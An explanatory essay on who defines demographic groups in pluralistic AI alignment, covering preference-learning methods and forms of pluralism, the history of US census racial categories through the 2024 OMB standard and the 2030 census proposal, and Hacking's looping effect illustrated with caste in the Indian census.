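# Who Defines the Groups in Pluralistic AI Alignment, and What Follows from the Choice

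## What pluralistic alignment is and where groups enter it

Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to build AI systems that reflect the differing values of many people, whereas ordinary training aims at one averaged preference. Most of the research concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers usually sort people into groups by country, age, gender, race, religion or political party, so somebody has to decide which groups to include and who belongs in each.

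An appendix to *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) contains one such list. The researchers wanted to stop a language model from treating people differently by age, gender or race. Their goal was to reduce discrimination, not to increase pluralism, but they faced the same problem of sorting people into groups. They searched a collection of rated chatbot conversations from the AI company Anthropic for demographic keywords, kept the 35,567 samples that contained any, and grouped the keywords into tables. The race table has five rows: White, Black, Asian, Latino and Indigenous. The Asian row is the longest, with eight keywords that range from nationalities such as "korean" to regions such as "south asian". The Indigenous row includes "pacific island", and the White row contains "caucasian", "white", "european" and "middle eastern".

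Putting "middle eastern" under White matches the definition used in US government statistics until 2024, when the government gave Middle Eastern and North African people their own category. Wang and colleagues give no source for the grouping, so the match may be a coincidence. The gender table is also odd, because its Non-binary row contains "gay" and "lesbian", which are words for sexual orientation.

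The four age rows, three gender rows and five race rows gave 60 bins, and training penalised the model when its scores followed a different pattern in one bin than in another. If the scores ran lower for texts about Middle Eastern people than for texts about Europeans, the penalty would have no direct way to register the gap, because both kinds of text would sit in the same race row. The test used afterwards was no more able to detect it, because the questions that state a person's race offer only white, Black, Asian, Hispanic and Native American. Across that test and a version that hints at race through names, the average discrimination score fell from 0.121 to 0.058 in the better of two variants, a real improvement for the listed groups.

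### How a model learns from preferences

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of documents. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes the result as a document generator with the biases of its documents. Post-training then turns the generator into an assistant, and most methods for doing this use human feedback.

The best-known alignment method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those picks by giving each response a score. The developers adjust the language model so that its responses get high scores, with a penalty for becoming too different from the original model.

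A formula called the Bradley-Terry model usually connects scores to picks. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of two responses, then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

Equal scores mean that people pick A half the time, and a lead of about 1.4 means that they pick A roughly 80% of the time. The same $r$ applies to everyone. Suppose the raters picked A in 80% of comparisons. The fitted scores are the same whether every rater picks A 80% of the time, or 80% of the raters always pick A and the rest always pick B. Only the second case is a disagreement between people, and the reward model cannot represent it.

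*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives an example of the harm this can do. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback, including whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most of the customers are well off and would rather see something else, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less often. This greatly harms the students who needed the grant, for only a small benefit to the majority.

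In a hypothetical case, mentioning the grant reduces the benefit to 80% of customers by 0.1 units and increases it for the other 20% by 0.9. The mention leaves customers better off by 0.1 on average, but they prefer the response without it 80 to 20, so the reward model scores the mention lower. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats the alternatives, which doesn't account for how much each comparison matters to the person making it.

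Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call the imaginary person who holds the fitted scores a "mythical user". They study the worst-case ratio of the best average benefit any model could give real users to the average benefit the trained model gives them. The results depend on $\beta$, which measures how sharply people's choices follow their preferences. For RLHF, the ratio is at least about $\beta$ when $\beta$ is large, and it can grow exponentially in $\beta$ when the model must also stay near its starting point. If each user supplies a single comparison, no method can guarantee a ratio below about $\beta/2$. These are worst-case results, so the ratio may be far lower on an ordinary dataset.

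There is some evidence of narrowing in actual models. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) compared survey answers from the United States, Japan and Germany with models' answers before and after alignment. For Google's Gemma 7B, the distance from the US answers rose from 0.36 to 0.52, where zero is a perfect match, and the distance also rose in nearly all the other comparisons. Those models are now old, and most were small. *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (Sorensen, 2025) again found that instruction tuning, a common form of post-training, moves models away from human answer distributions.

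Raters' disagreement is not always worth keeping. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some picks come from people who had no settled preference, in which case there is nothing to represent. Human picks are also no longer the only material. Anthropic trains its model Claude partly on data made with a written constitution, and *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes rubrics, which are written scoring criteria, as the other main kind of supervision where nobody can simply check the answer. Someone still has to write the constitution or the rubric, so the question of whose values count then applies to the people who write it.

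### Three forms of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues define three things that a pluralistic model might do. The question of whether a city should expand car-free streets, from *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), can illustrate all three. Suppose 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions and 20% want to keep access as it is.

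A model with Overton pluralism describes all three positions. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies the public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer falls inside the window if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population agree with it. The share of people who agree with an answer matters only in deciding whether it falls inside the window.

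A steerable model answers from a perspective that someone specifies. If asked to answer as residents with limited mobility would, it should give the answer those residents give. A change of answer alone is weak evidence that it does this, since the model may have moved towards a stereotype. Wu and Bodhwani therefore propose to measure whether naming the group brings the model's answers closer to those that members of the group gave when asked.

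With distributional pluralism the model matches the shares. Over a hundred tries it would favour broad expansion about fifty times, exemptions thirty times and the present arrangement twenty times. In symbols, for a question $x$, an answer $y$ and a set of people $g$,

$$P_{\text{model}}(y \mid x) \approx P_{\text{people}}(y \mid x, g)$$

Forms of pluralistic alignment can conflict. When 20% of people hold a position, an Overton response mentions it every time, while a distributional model gives it in one response out of five.

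All three need a set of people whose judgments decide whether the model has succeeded. This set is the human reference, and Wu and Bodhwani distinguish three kinds: a whole population, a country or region, and a subgroup. The same model can succeed against one reference and fail against another. In their example, two groups of equal size choose option A with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, while the model gives 0.2 for the first group and 0.8 for the second. Both the people and the model average 0.5, so the model matches the whole population exactly but is off by 0.6 for each group.

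Nobody has settled what the reference population should be for a chatbot with users everywhere. Sorensen and colleagues raise the question for ChatGPT but don't answer it. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) lists global users, local communities, domain experts and historically marginalised groups as candidates. It adds that existing opinion distributions already reflect inequality, so copying them accurately may also copy exclusions.

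A human reference need not contain any groups, however. Overton pluralism does without them most easily, and all four works on it that met Wu and Bodhwani's criteria used an undivided population. But a position with little support overall may be the usual one in a small community, and a threshold of support for the whole city could exclude it. Steerable pluralism needs a condition, but the condition can be a value or a school of thought. A model can follow the instruction "Put access for people with limited mobility first" without anyone deciding who counts as having limited mobility. Someone has to decide who belongs to a group only when the model is steered towards that group by name. Distributional pluralism needs a defined population, but the population need not be divided into groups. In practice it tends to be, because survey researchers routinely divide their samples by age and gender.

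### Five points where a group label can enter

Developers who use groups can bring them in when they recruit raters, record metadata, condition the model, weight the groups or evaluate the results. A project may use group labels at one of these stages and drop them at the next.

Groups first enter pluralistic alignment when developers recruit raters. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries, of widely varied age, gender, race and education, to rank chatbot responses. About a third lived in the United States, and everyone had to read English. OpenAI then used only the preferences that the crowd shared and left the disagreements to later research, so the variety of the pool did not yet lead to a variety of alignment targets. Who should be in a pool depends on its purpose. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes diversity from representativeness.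 For example, a pool of ten people from each of ten religions is diverse but matches the religious mix of almost no country. The paper argues that a pool's make-up bears directly on fairness if the raters act as a kind of small legislature, but that worries about it are misplaced if they merely extend the designers' own judgment.

Next, someone must record who the raters are. In the Pell Grant example, the chatbot company did not feed income into the reward model, and a developer who never recorded income cannot check later for a pattern by income. Data that do record such details can still leave people out. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) uses US survey answers from the Pew Research Center and reduces the respondents' details to 13 groups on five axes: party, gender, education, income and marital status. The researchers chose these axes so that every group had enough respondents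 per question for its most common answer to be stable. The political data exclude respondents who leaned towards neither party, did not know or would not say.

Conditioning means giving the model a label and asking for a matching answer. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this on a large scale. For each survey question, its system always uses age and gender, and a language model selects which of education, religion and ethnicity to add, based on their relevance. The system forms every combination of the chosen attributes, discards the implausible ones, writes a persona for each group and generates several viewpoints per persona. No member of these groups takes part at this stage, so the viewpoints come entirely from the labels and the language model's associations with them.

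The viewpoints then have to be combined into one prediction for the country, so each group needs a weight. Wu and colleagues tried weighting groups by estimated population share, weighting them equally, and giving smaller groups more influence. Equal weights matched the real survey answers best overall, but only slightly (a distance of 0.276 against 0.284 for population weights with one of the models, Qwen3-14B). This is slightly awkward, because population weights should do best if the prediction for each group and the estimate of its size are both right. Equal weighting also makes the outcome depend on how finely people are divided into groups. With three groups, each has a third of the influence, but splitting one of them in two gives the same people half.

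Evaluation is the last point where groups enter, and the easiest to overlook. A score averaged over all answers mostly reflects the largest groups. An average over groups counts each group equally, and a worst-group score shows where the model fails most. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works and counted a work as having a subgroup reference only if it tested the model against that subgroup's own judgments. Labels used only for conditioning, weighting or balancing a sample did not count.

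### Which groups, what they mean and who is in them

Using group labels at any of these points requires deciding which groups to list, how to define each one, and how to place people in them. The list and its definitions form a group taxonomy. People can place themselves in a group (self-identification), or another person or a computer program can place them in one (ascription).

The income axis in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* shows that listing groups, defining them and placing people in them are separate decisions. The paper lists low, middle and high income groups, defines them by the survey's own income bands, and places respondents by what they reported. Cutting the sample into equal thirds would have kept the same three names but moved people between groups. The keyword table of Wang and colleagues lists five races, includes "middle eastern" in the definition of White, and assigns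 groups by word match. Adding a separate Middle Eastern row would change the list and narrow the definition of White, but the word match could stay the same.

Papers often list their groups but say much less about how they chose them or decided who belongs to each. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) asks researchers to explain both decisions and warns that they significantly affect the result. Its example is image datasets, where third parties label the people in the pictures. The labellers can judge skin tone or facial features, but the people pictured might have described their own race differently.

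## How the United States defines its official racial and ethnic categories

Two federal agencies do most of the US government's racial classification. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, sets the categories for all federal data in Statistical Policy Directive No. 15. The Census Bureau asks the questions, both in the census, which counts everyone every ten years, and in the American Community Survey (ACS), which surveys a sample of households year-round. For almost two centuries before Directive 15 was issued in 1977, Congress and census officials changed the categories from one census to the next, often because someone wanted a particular statistic.

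### Census categories before 1977

*Counting Race* (Mandapat, 2025) lists categories from the first census, in 1790: free white males, free white females, all other free persons, and slaves. The Constitution gave each state seats in the House of Representatives according to its free population plus three-fifths of its enslaved people, so census takers had to count the two groups separately. Congress added the distinction between white and other free people, which this formula did not require, after James Madison argued that a census could also describe the population for legislators.

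The census added "mulatto", a category for people of mixed Black and white ancestry, in 1850. Josiah Nott, an Alabama physician, believed that Black and white people were separate species and that their children were short-lived hybrids, and he wanted figures to prove it. Senator Joseph Underwood of Kentucky argued for collecting those figures. The 1870 instructions still told census takers that "important scientific results" depended on identifying mulattoes correctly.

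Congress required finer racial distinctions in the 1890 census after Joseph Wheeler, a congressman from Alabama, proposed collecting birth and death rates for people of mixed race. Census takers had to record anyone with three-eighths to five-eighths "black blood" as a mulatto, anyone with a quarter as a quadroon, and anyone with an eighth or less as an octoroon. They had no way of measuring this, and the Census Office itself called the resulting figures misleading. The census never used quadroon or octoroon again. It dropped mulatto in 1900, restored it in 1910 and 1920, and removed it permanently in 1930. By then the Census Bureau accepted that a person's classification depended heavily on which census taker made it. From 1930, census takers were to record anyone with any Black ancestry as "Negro".

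The Asian categories on the census came out of arguments about immigration. Census takers counted Chinese people separately in California in 1860 and across the country from 1870. Politicians in the western states wanted the number for their campaign against Chinese immigration, and in 1882 Congress barred Chinese labourers from entering the country. The census listed "Hindu" as a race from 1920 to 1940 and applied it to people from India of any religion, including the many who were Sikhs. The Census Bureau seems to have made this choice on its own. In its report on the 1910 count, it conceded that Indians were Caucasian by the racial science of the day, but it grouped them with the nonwhite population on the grounds that most Americans took "white" to mean European and that Indian civilisation was so different from Europe's.

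The Census Bureau used "Mexican" as a race only in the 1930 census, adding it while Congress was debating limits on immigration from Mexico. It counted about 1.4 million people in the category, which covered people born in Mexico, or with parents born there, who were not "definitely white" or of another listed race. The Mexican government and the League of United Latin American Citizens objected, partly because naturalisation law at the time was open to white people and people of African descent but closed to most others. By 1940 the Bureau was again recording Mexicans as white unless they were clearly Indian or of some other race.

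In all these counts the census taker normally decided what race a person was. That changed mainly for reasons of cost and accuracy, and much less because people claimed a right to define themselves. Studies of the 1950 census had shown that individual census takers introduced errors, and a form that the household filled in was cheaper. Many households received such forms in 1960, and by 1970 self-identification was the normal method. Even when a category such as "Negro" kept its name, it now recorded the answer chosen by the person, or by whoever filled in the household's form, instead of the census taker's judgment.

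Around the same time, members of the groups themselves began asking for categories. Mexican American organisations pressed for a count of their population, and the 1970 census included a question about Spanish origin for a sample of households. In 1976 Congress required federal agencies to publish statistics on Americans of Spanish origin, and the 1980 census included the question for everyone.

### Directive 15 in 1977 and 1997

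The civil rights laws of the 1960s created a new use for racial statistics. Agencies needed them to find out whether employers or schools were discriminating, but different agencies used different lists of categories. In 1973 a federal committee on education complained that it could not get comparable figures on Mexican American, Puerto Rican and American Indian students. The work that followed led to Directive 15. The Office of Management and Budget (2024) also traces the standard largely to the government's new duty to enforce civil rights law.

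The Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026) lists the original categories as four races (American Indian or Alaskan Native, Asian or Pacific Islander, Black, and White) and two ethnic categories (Hispanic origin and not of Hispanic origin). Agencies were to use them for civil rights monitoring, grant and programme records, and statistics. An early draft had grouped people from the Indian subcontinent with whites. The Association of Indians in America campaigned for recognition as a minority, and the final version classified them as Asian or Pacific Islander. Within about forty years, the government had listed Indians as a separate race, counted them as white, and then classified them as Asian.

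The four races of 1977 formed a partition, with every person in exactly one group. The directive's rule for people of mixed ancestry was to use "the category which most closely reflects the individual's recognition in his community". This is ascription, because the category depends on how the community sees the person. The rule was also hard to reconcile with a census in which people now answered for themselves.

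In the 1990s, parents of mixed-race children led the opposition to forms that allowed only one race. Groups such as Project RACE and the Association of MultiEthnic Americans asked for a "multiracial" box so that children would not have to choose between their parents' races. Civil rights organisations including the NAACP feared that such a box would reduce the count of Black people that anti-discrimination law relied on. In 1997, OMB rejected the box but let people choose more than one race. A person with a Black and a white parent could now tick both, and statisticians could still count them among those who had ticked Black.

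That left open which group a person who reported more than one race belonged to in a civil rights case. In a 2000 bulletin, OMB told agencies to count anyone who reported white and one minority race with the minority race. This was practical, though its effect was fairly similar to that of the 1930 instruction. OMB withdrew the bulletin in 2024.

The 1997 revision also made self-identification the preferred method, "except in instances where observer identification is more practical" (quoted by the Congressional Research Service). It also separated Pacific Islanders from Asians. Native Hawaiians had asked for this change, arguing that combined figures hid their circumstances because the Asian population was much larger. The 2000 census was the first to let people report more than one race, and 6.8 million did. The number was 9 million in 2010. Contreras (2026) reports in *Race questions face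 new fight ahead of 2030 Census* that it had reached 33.8 million, or 10.2% of the population, by 2020. The Census Bureau attributes a substantial share of the increase since 2010 to better questions and changes in how it coded the answers, rather than to demographic change.

### The 2024 revision

The separate question about Hispanic origin worked poorly. Forms asked people first whether they were Hispanic and then what race they were, and many Hispanic people did not recognise themselves in any of the listed races. In 2020, 43.5% of Hispanic people, more than 23 million, either gave no race or were counted as "Some Other Race" alone. Directive 15's minimum list does not include this residual category, but the Census Bureau's form does. According to the Census Quality Reinforcement Task Force (2026), a group of census data specialists, the category included 15.1% of everyone counted in 2020,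 and over 90% of the people in it were Hispanic.

The Census Bureau had been testing a single combined question on race and ethnicity for years. An experiment alongside the 2010 census covered about 500,000 housing units. The 2015 National Content Test covered 1.2 million and included about 75,000 repeat interviews to find out how people preferred to identify. According to the Census Quality Reinforcement Task Force's summary of the 2015 results, "Some Other Race" fell to about 1% of responses when the form used a combined question with detailed checkboxes. The shares of people identifying as Black, Asian or Pacific Islander did not change significantly.

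OMB had considered the change before. An earlier working group published its proposals for comment in 2017, but the first Trump administration stalled them, and the 2020 census used the old questions. A second working group started in 2022, with staff from 34 federal agencies and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law. It received more than 20,000 written comments and held 94 listening sessions. OMB adopted most of its recommendations in March 2024.

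| | 1977 | 1997 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum categories | American Indian or Alaskan Native; Asian or Pacific Islander; Black; White | Five: the 1977 list, with Pacific Islanders split from Asians as "Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander" and Black renamed "Black or African American" | The five of 1997, without the word "Other" in the Pacific Islander name, plus Hispanic or Latino and Middle Eastern or North African |
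| Hispanic origin | An ethnicity, separate from race | An ethnicity, separate from race | One of the seven categories |
| More than one answer | No | Yes, for race | Yes, for any category |
| How to place people | By recognition in the community, if ancestry is mixed | Self-identification preferred | Self-report wherever possible |

The new question reads "What is your race and/or ethnicity?" and asks people to select all that apply. One selection is a complete answer, so people who select only Hispanic or Latino no longer leave a separate race question blank. Agencies must not tell people that some of the seven categories are races and others are ethnicities. Middle Eastern or North African (MENA) people, whom the 1977 and 1997 versions defined as white, now have their own category.

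The main objection to the combined question came from Afro-Latinos, who feared that many of them would tick only Hispanic. The 2015 test found no significant difference between the two formats in the estimated size of the Afro-Latino population. But the working group also interviewed people who had described themselves as both Hispanic and Black when it recruited them, and about half of them ticked only Hispanic on the combined question. The test is a much better guide to national totals, but the interviews suggest that the same people may still answer differently from one form to the next. The Office of Management and Budget made the problem a priority for research.

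Small changes in wording can matter as much as the list of categories. The working group wanted to add the sentence "Note, you may report more than one group" to encourage multiple answers. OMB left it out because later testing showed a sizeable drop in multiple answers when the sentence was included.

Agencies must now also collect detailed subgroups by default. Under Asian, for example, the form offers Chinese, Asian Indian, Filipino, Vietnamese, Korean and Japanese, plus a space for any other group. OMB chose the six largest populations in each category according to the 2020 census, because larger samples give more precise figures and are less likely to expose individuals. The first proposal for the MENA category would instead have balanced the list, with two Arab nationalities from the Middle East, two from North Africa and two non-Arab nationalities. Choosing by size added Iraqi and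 moved Moroccan to the examples beside the write-in space. American Indian or Alaska Native has no required subgroups, only a write-in space. An agency can ask for an exemption if the detail isn't worth the burden or the risk to privacy, and it can use different subgroups with permission, as long as they can be combined into the seven categories.

OMB turned down many other requests, including those for separate Caribbean, sub-Saharan African, South Asian, Southeast Asian and Mediterranean categories. It also declined to add a way to identify descendants of people enslaved in the United States, which most of those who commented on the subject wanted. Some civil rights groups opposed the idea, partly because they worried it would confuse people and damage the Black count. OMB also refused to allow a "prefer not to respond" box, although answering is voluntary in nearly all federal data collections.

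### Ancestry, place, culture and tribe

In its 2024 notice, the Office of Management and Budget describes the categories as sociopolitical constructs and says it is not attempting to define race biologically or genetically. The definitions do not follow a single principle. Five of the seven cover people with "origins in any of the original peoples of" some part of the world. These five combine ancestry with geography, and the ancestry is meant to be old. For example, a family that moved from India to Kenya three generations ago is Asian, because the original peoples of Kenya are not its ancestors.

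Where other definitions refer to "original peoples", the definition of the Black category refers to "the Black racial groups of Africa", so applying it requires already knowing which groups are racially Black. Some such qualifier is needed because Africa also contains Egyptians, whom OMB lists as an example under Middle Eastern or North African (MENA). The boundary between the two categories is therefore partly geographic and partly a judgment about race. Several commenters wanted Somalis and Sudanese in the MENA category, but most people who identified as Somali or Sudanese in the 2015 test did not choose it, and OMB lists Somali as an example under Black.

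Hispanic or Latino is the only category whose definition mentions culture. It covers six named groups, including Mexicans, Cubans and Guatemalans, and any "other Central or South American or Spanish culture or origin". A U.S. resident whose grandparents emigrated from Germany to Argentina fits the definition of White, which is based on original peoples, and also fits the definition of Hispanic through culture or origin. A Maya man from Guatemala also fits two definitions, since Maya is listed as an example under American Indian and Guatemalan under Hispanic. Each of them may tick one box or both, and either answer is complete.

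The 1997 definition of the American Indian category, in force until 2024, required a person to have the relevant ancestry and to maintain "tribal affiliation or community attachment". No other category required a continuing tie to a community. OMB dropped the phrase with the support of the National Congress of American Indians, the main national organisation of tribal governments. It also listed Central America alongside North and South America. The category now rests on ancestry and self-report alone, so it can include people whom no tribe would recognise as a member. OMB notes that it does not intend the category to measure tribal enrolment or to affect the political relationship between tribes and the federal government.

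The standard also no longer places each person in only one group. OMB encourages, among other methods, publishing counts of people "alone or in combination", which include a person who ticks Black and White in both totals. If 100 people answer and 10 of them tick two boxes, the groups add up to 110. Many statistical methods need each person in exactly one group, so anyone using them has to add a rule that the respondents never saw. The usual rule creates a "Multiracial" group, which puts a person of Black and white parentage together with one of Japanese and Samoan parentage.

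### Schools, employers, medicine and polling

Directive 15 binds only federal agencies, but its categories spread to the rest of the country, largely through the forms those agencies send out. A school district that receives federal money has to report on its students, and the easiest way is to use the government's categories on its own enrolment form.

The EEOC has collected racial breakdowns from large companies since 1966, before Directive 15 existed, at first using categories such as "Negro" and "Oriental". It later revised its form to match the directive, and from 2007 the form had seven groups: Hispanic or Latino, five races, and "two or more races". The Department of Education adopted the same seven groups in 2007 and gave schools until the 2010–11 school year to start using them.

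Both agencies needed totals that added up to 100%, so they gave Hispanic precedence over the other categories. Suppose a student marks Hispanic and Black. The school's report would count him as Hispanic and leave him out of the Black total. The 2020 census would count the same answer as Hispanic by ethnicity and Black by race, and an "alone or in combination" count under the 2024 standard would include him in both groups. With narrow exceptions, the 2024 standard forbids agencies to apply different tabulation rules to different categories in the same table, which should end the precedence rule wherever agencies implement the standard.

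A 1993 law requires the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of medical research, to ensure that the clinical studies it funds include members of minority groups. Researchers use the Directive 15 categories to report whom they enrolled. In 2005 the Food and Drug Administration recommended the same categories for drug trials, and hospitals' electronic records commonly use them too. When OMB consulted the public about more detailed subgroups, health organisations were prominent supporters, because a single figure for Asian or Black people can hide large differences in health between subgroups.

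Pollsters have no legal duty to use the categories, but they need census figures to correct their samples. If a group makes up 12% of adults but only 8% of the people who answered a poll, each answer from that group receives a weight of 12/8, or 1.5. The calculation works only if the pollster and the Census Bureau define the group the same way, so pollsters tend to copy the Bureau's question. Market researchers depend on the same figures. The Insights Association, a trade body, warned the Commerce Secretary that losing census data on race would "hobble" its members' work (*Proposal to End Race and Ethnicity Data in 2030 Census*, 2026). The association has a commercial interest in free official data, but that interest is good evidence of how much the industry relies on it.

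### Delays to the 2024 standard

OMB originally gave agencies until 28 September 2025 to submit plans for the new standard and until 28 March 2029 to change their forms. In an April 2024 post, the Census Bureau (2024) said its director expected to answer the combined question in the 2030 census, and that November the Bureau chose 2027 as the year to introduce the question in the ACS.

The second Trump administration has delayed the 2024 standard but has not repealed it. In September 2025 the Office of Management and Budget moved the deadline for agencies' plans to 28 March 2026 and the deadline for changing forms to 28 September 2029, while confirming that the standard remained in effect. In December 2025 the office's chief statistician, Mark Calabria, said that the administration was reviewing both the standard and how the previous administration had approved it. He added that it was too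 early to predict the outcome, as NHPR's *Trump official signals potential rollback of changes to census racial categories* reported. In March 2026 the office extended the deadline for plans to 28 March 2027 but did not change the 2029 deadline.

The Census Bureau initially kept to its own timetable. Its December 2025 notice still included the new question in the 2027 ACS, as The Census Project's *Federal Register Notice on Puerto Rico Community Survey and ACS Revisions* (2025) shows. The follow-up notice in May 2026 did not mention the question. The Bureau disclosed its decision to use the 1997 standards in a supporting document, quoted in Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026), although it had told the same outlet the opposite in April.

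The Bureau gave OMB's March extension as its reason. The Census Quality Reinforcement Task Force, which wants the new question, correctly objects that the extension covered only the plans, since OMB's bulletin explicitly leaves every other deadline unchanged. The task force also argues that introducing the question in 2028 or later would leave too little time to correct any problem before the 2030 census. The ACS starts each year's collection in January and publishes the results in the autumn of the following year, so results from 2028 would arrive in September 2029 and results from 2029 would arrive after the census.

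The Bureau's field test for 2030, which ended in Alabama and South Carolina on 31 August 2026, also used the race and ethnicity questions from 2020. At the end of 2026, the government's largest household survey still follows the previous standard rather than the one in force. Some agencies have already changed their forms, so two federal datasets from the same year may define "White" differently.

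### The proposal to stop asking about race in the 2030 census

On 10 September 2026 the Census Bureau published a proposed rule that would bar questions about race, ethnicity and sexual orientation from the 2030 census form. It would also exclude noncitizens without a green card, the permit for permanent residence, from the count that determines each state's seats in Congress. The Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) argues that the Constitution requires only a count for that purpose, and that the process should be "colorblind". Schneider (2026), in *Millions wouldn’t be counted and race & ethnicity data wouldn’t be gathered*, gives two more of the official reasons, that the questions put privacy at risk and that a form without them would get more responses. Schneider also points out that a few months earlier the same administration had banned the privacy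 protections used for the 2020 census.

The proposal would not amend Directive 15. According to the Office of Management and Budget's *The 2024 Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2024), the standard sets the categories for agencies that collect data on race but does not require any agency to collect it. The Census Bureau could therefore drop the question from the census and still comply, and the seven categories would continue to apply to other federal surveys and forms. OMB could also return to the 1997 categories after its review while the Census Bureau kept asking about race in the census.

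The ACS would keep its questions under the proposal. But the ACS is a sample, and statisticians check and adjust samples against the full census count, as Terri Ann Lowenthal, a census consultant and former congressional staff director, explains in Axios' *Trump's census plan could reshape voting maps, eliminate race questions* (2026). The loss would be greatest for small groups and small places, where a sample may contain only a handful of people.

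The Bureau might try to fill the gap from records the government already holds, which it already combines to assign race and ethnicity. But Contreras reports that the Bureau has not explained how it would produce detailed racial counts without asking people, or whether records would replace their answers. If they did, the census would in effect return to ascription, with race assigned from a database instead of by a census taker.

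The Bureau extended the comment deadline from 13 October to 2 November. It received nearly 150,000 comments, most of them opposed, according to The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026). In an outside analysis of the 52,424 comments published by mid-October, 86% opposed the proposal as a whole and 88% addressed the removal of the race and ethnicity questions. People who write to a federal agency are not a representative sample of the public, so these figures show the strength of organised opposition more than public opinion. In the House, 153 Democrats filed comments against the rule and 45 Republicans filed in support.

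On 13 November 2026 the rule was still a proposal. The administration must send Congress the list of topics for the 2030 census by 1 April 2027 and the exact questions a year later. Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026) predicts legal challenges and notes that the Constitution gives Congress final authority over the census. A new president could also reverse the plan after taking office in January 2029, but the Bureau would then have little more than a year to put the question back on the form.

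## Whether official categories create the groups they count

Some people who want race off the census form think the question does harm because an official list of races teaches Americans to sort themselves by race. In a more careful version of this idea, the Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking argued that classifying people can change how they live, which can then make the classification wrong. He called this the looping effect. Where it occurs, a list of groups copied from a census partly reflects the effects of earlier lists.

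### How the looping effect works

Hacking's main example, in the London Review of Books essay *Making up people* (2006), is multiple personality. Around 1970 a few psychiatrists began diagnosing it in patients with two or three personalities each. Therapists encouraged patients to find more, and within a decade the average patient had 17. Talk shows spread the theory that childhood abuse caused it, and patients began to recover memories of abuse. By 1991 there was a bar for people with the diagnosis. Psychiatrists later renamed it dissociative identity disorder and no longer expected patients to have a roster of separate personalities, and patients stopped presenting that way.

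The loop starts when somebody names a kind of person. Institutions such as clinics or government agencies then use the name to decide how to treat people. Experts in those institutions study these people, and some of their findings reach the public. The people given the name learn what others expect of them and may conform, exaggerate or resist. Once enough of them have changed, the original description no longer fits, so the experts revise it and the process begins again.

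Hacking's claim is weaker than his phrase "making up people" might suggest. He thinks it is absurd to say that there were no high-functioning autistic people in 1950. But nobody then could think of themselves as one, or deal with family and employers as one, because the idea did not exist yet. A census category may similarly help make "Hispanic" an identity people can have, though it does not create anyone's Mexican ancestry.

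Counting and bureaucracy are two of the ten "engines" that Hacking lists as driving this process. For example, school systems use criteria to pick out children who need special help, and those criteria come to define what the children have. The tenth engine is resistance, as when gay people took control of a classification that doctors had made. Lambert points out in an essay on Hacking's human kinds that Hacking often had governments in mind. Nineteenth-century officials obsessively sorted suicides by motive, and Hacking thought this helped create practices such as the suicide note.

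A count can rise without anyone changing, so a rising count is easily mistaken for evidence of a loop. Hacking notes that nobody is sure whether autism has become more common or whether doctors now define it more broadly and look for it harder. The same doubt applies to the rise in the number of multiracial Americans since 2010. Good evidence of looping would show that the classification caused people to change what they called themselves or how they behaved.

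### Caste in the Indian census

British officials asked Indians about caste in the censuses from 1872 to 1931. Chandramouli, who ran India's 2011 census, argues in the newspaper column *Before and after popping the caste question in Census* (2026) that this turned fluid identities into rigid ones and made castes compete for status. The column is not a history, but there is plenty of evidence of the competition. In the 1901 census, officials ranked castes by social standing. By the 1911 census, officials in Bengal had received more than 50 kilograms of petitions from castes that wanted a new name or a higher place.

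Some castes also changed how they lived. Their associations told members to give up alcohol or to stop widows from remarrying, as higher castes did. Cattle-herding castes in northern India, previously known by names such as Ahir and Goala, formed associations that claimed the single name Yadav and descent from warriors. Yadav politicians have since governed two of India's largest states. These changes come fairly close to a complete loop, because the people classified changed both their conduct and the name officials recorded for them.

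Material benefits had a similar effect. From 1901, a law in Punjab barred most outsiders from buying farmland from members of officially listed "agricultural tribes". *Identity-Based Policies and Identity Manipulation* (Cassan, 2015) found that people switched to the listed castes in later censuses. This is strong evidence that people will change what they tell a census taker when land depends on it, but weaker evidence that they came to see themselves differently.

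Several historians object that caste divisions, and even caste counts, are much older than the British census. Norbert Peabody's *Cents, Sense, Census* (2001) describes officials in the kingdom of Marwar, in what is now Rajasthan, who counted households by caste in the seventeenth century. *Genetic Evidence for Recent Population Mixture in India* (Priya Moorjani and colleagues, 2013) found that India's ancestral populations mixed widely until about 1,900 years ago, after which marriage within the group became the norm. The British therefore can't have invented caste, but they may have changed which castes joined together and how much their rank mattered in public life.

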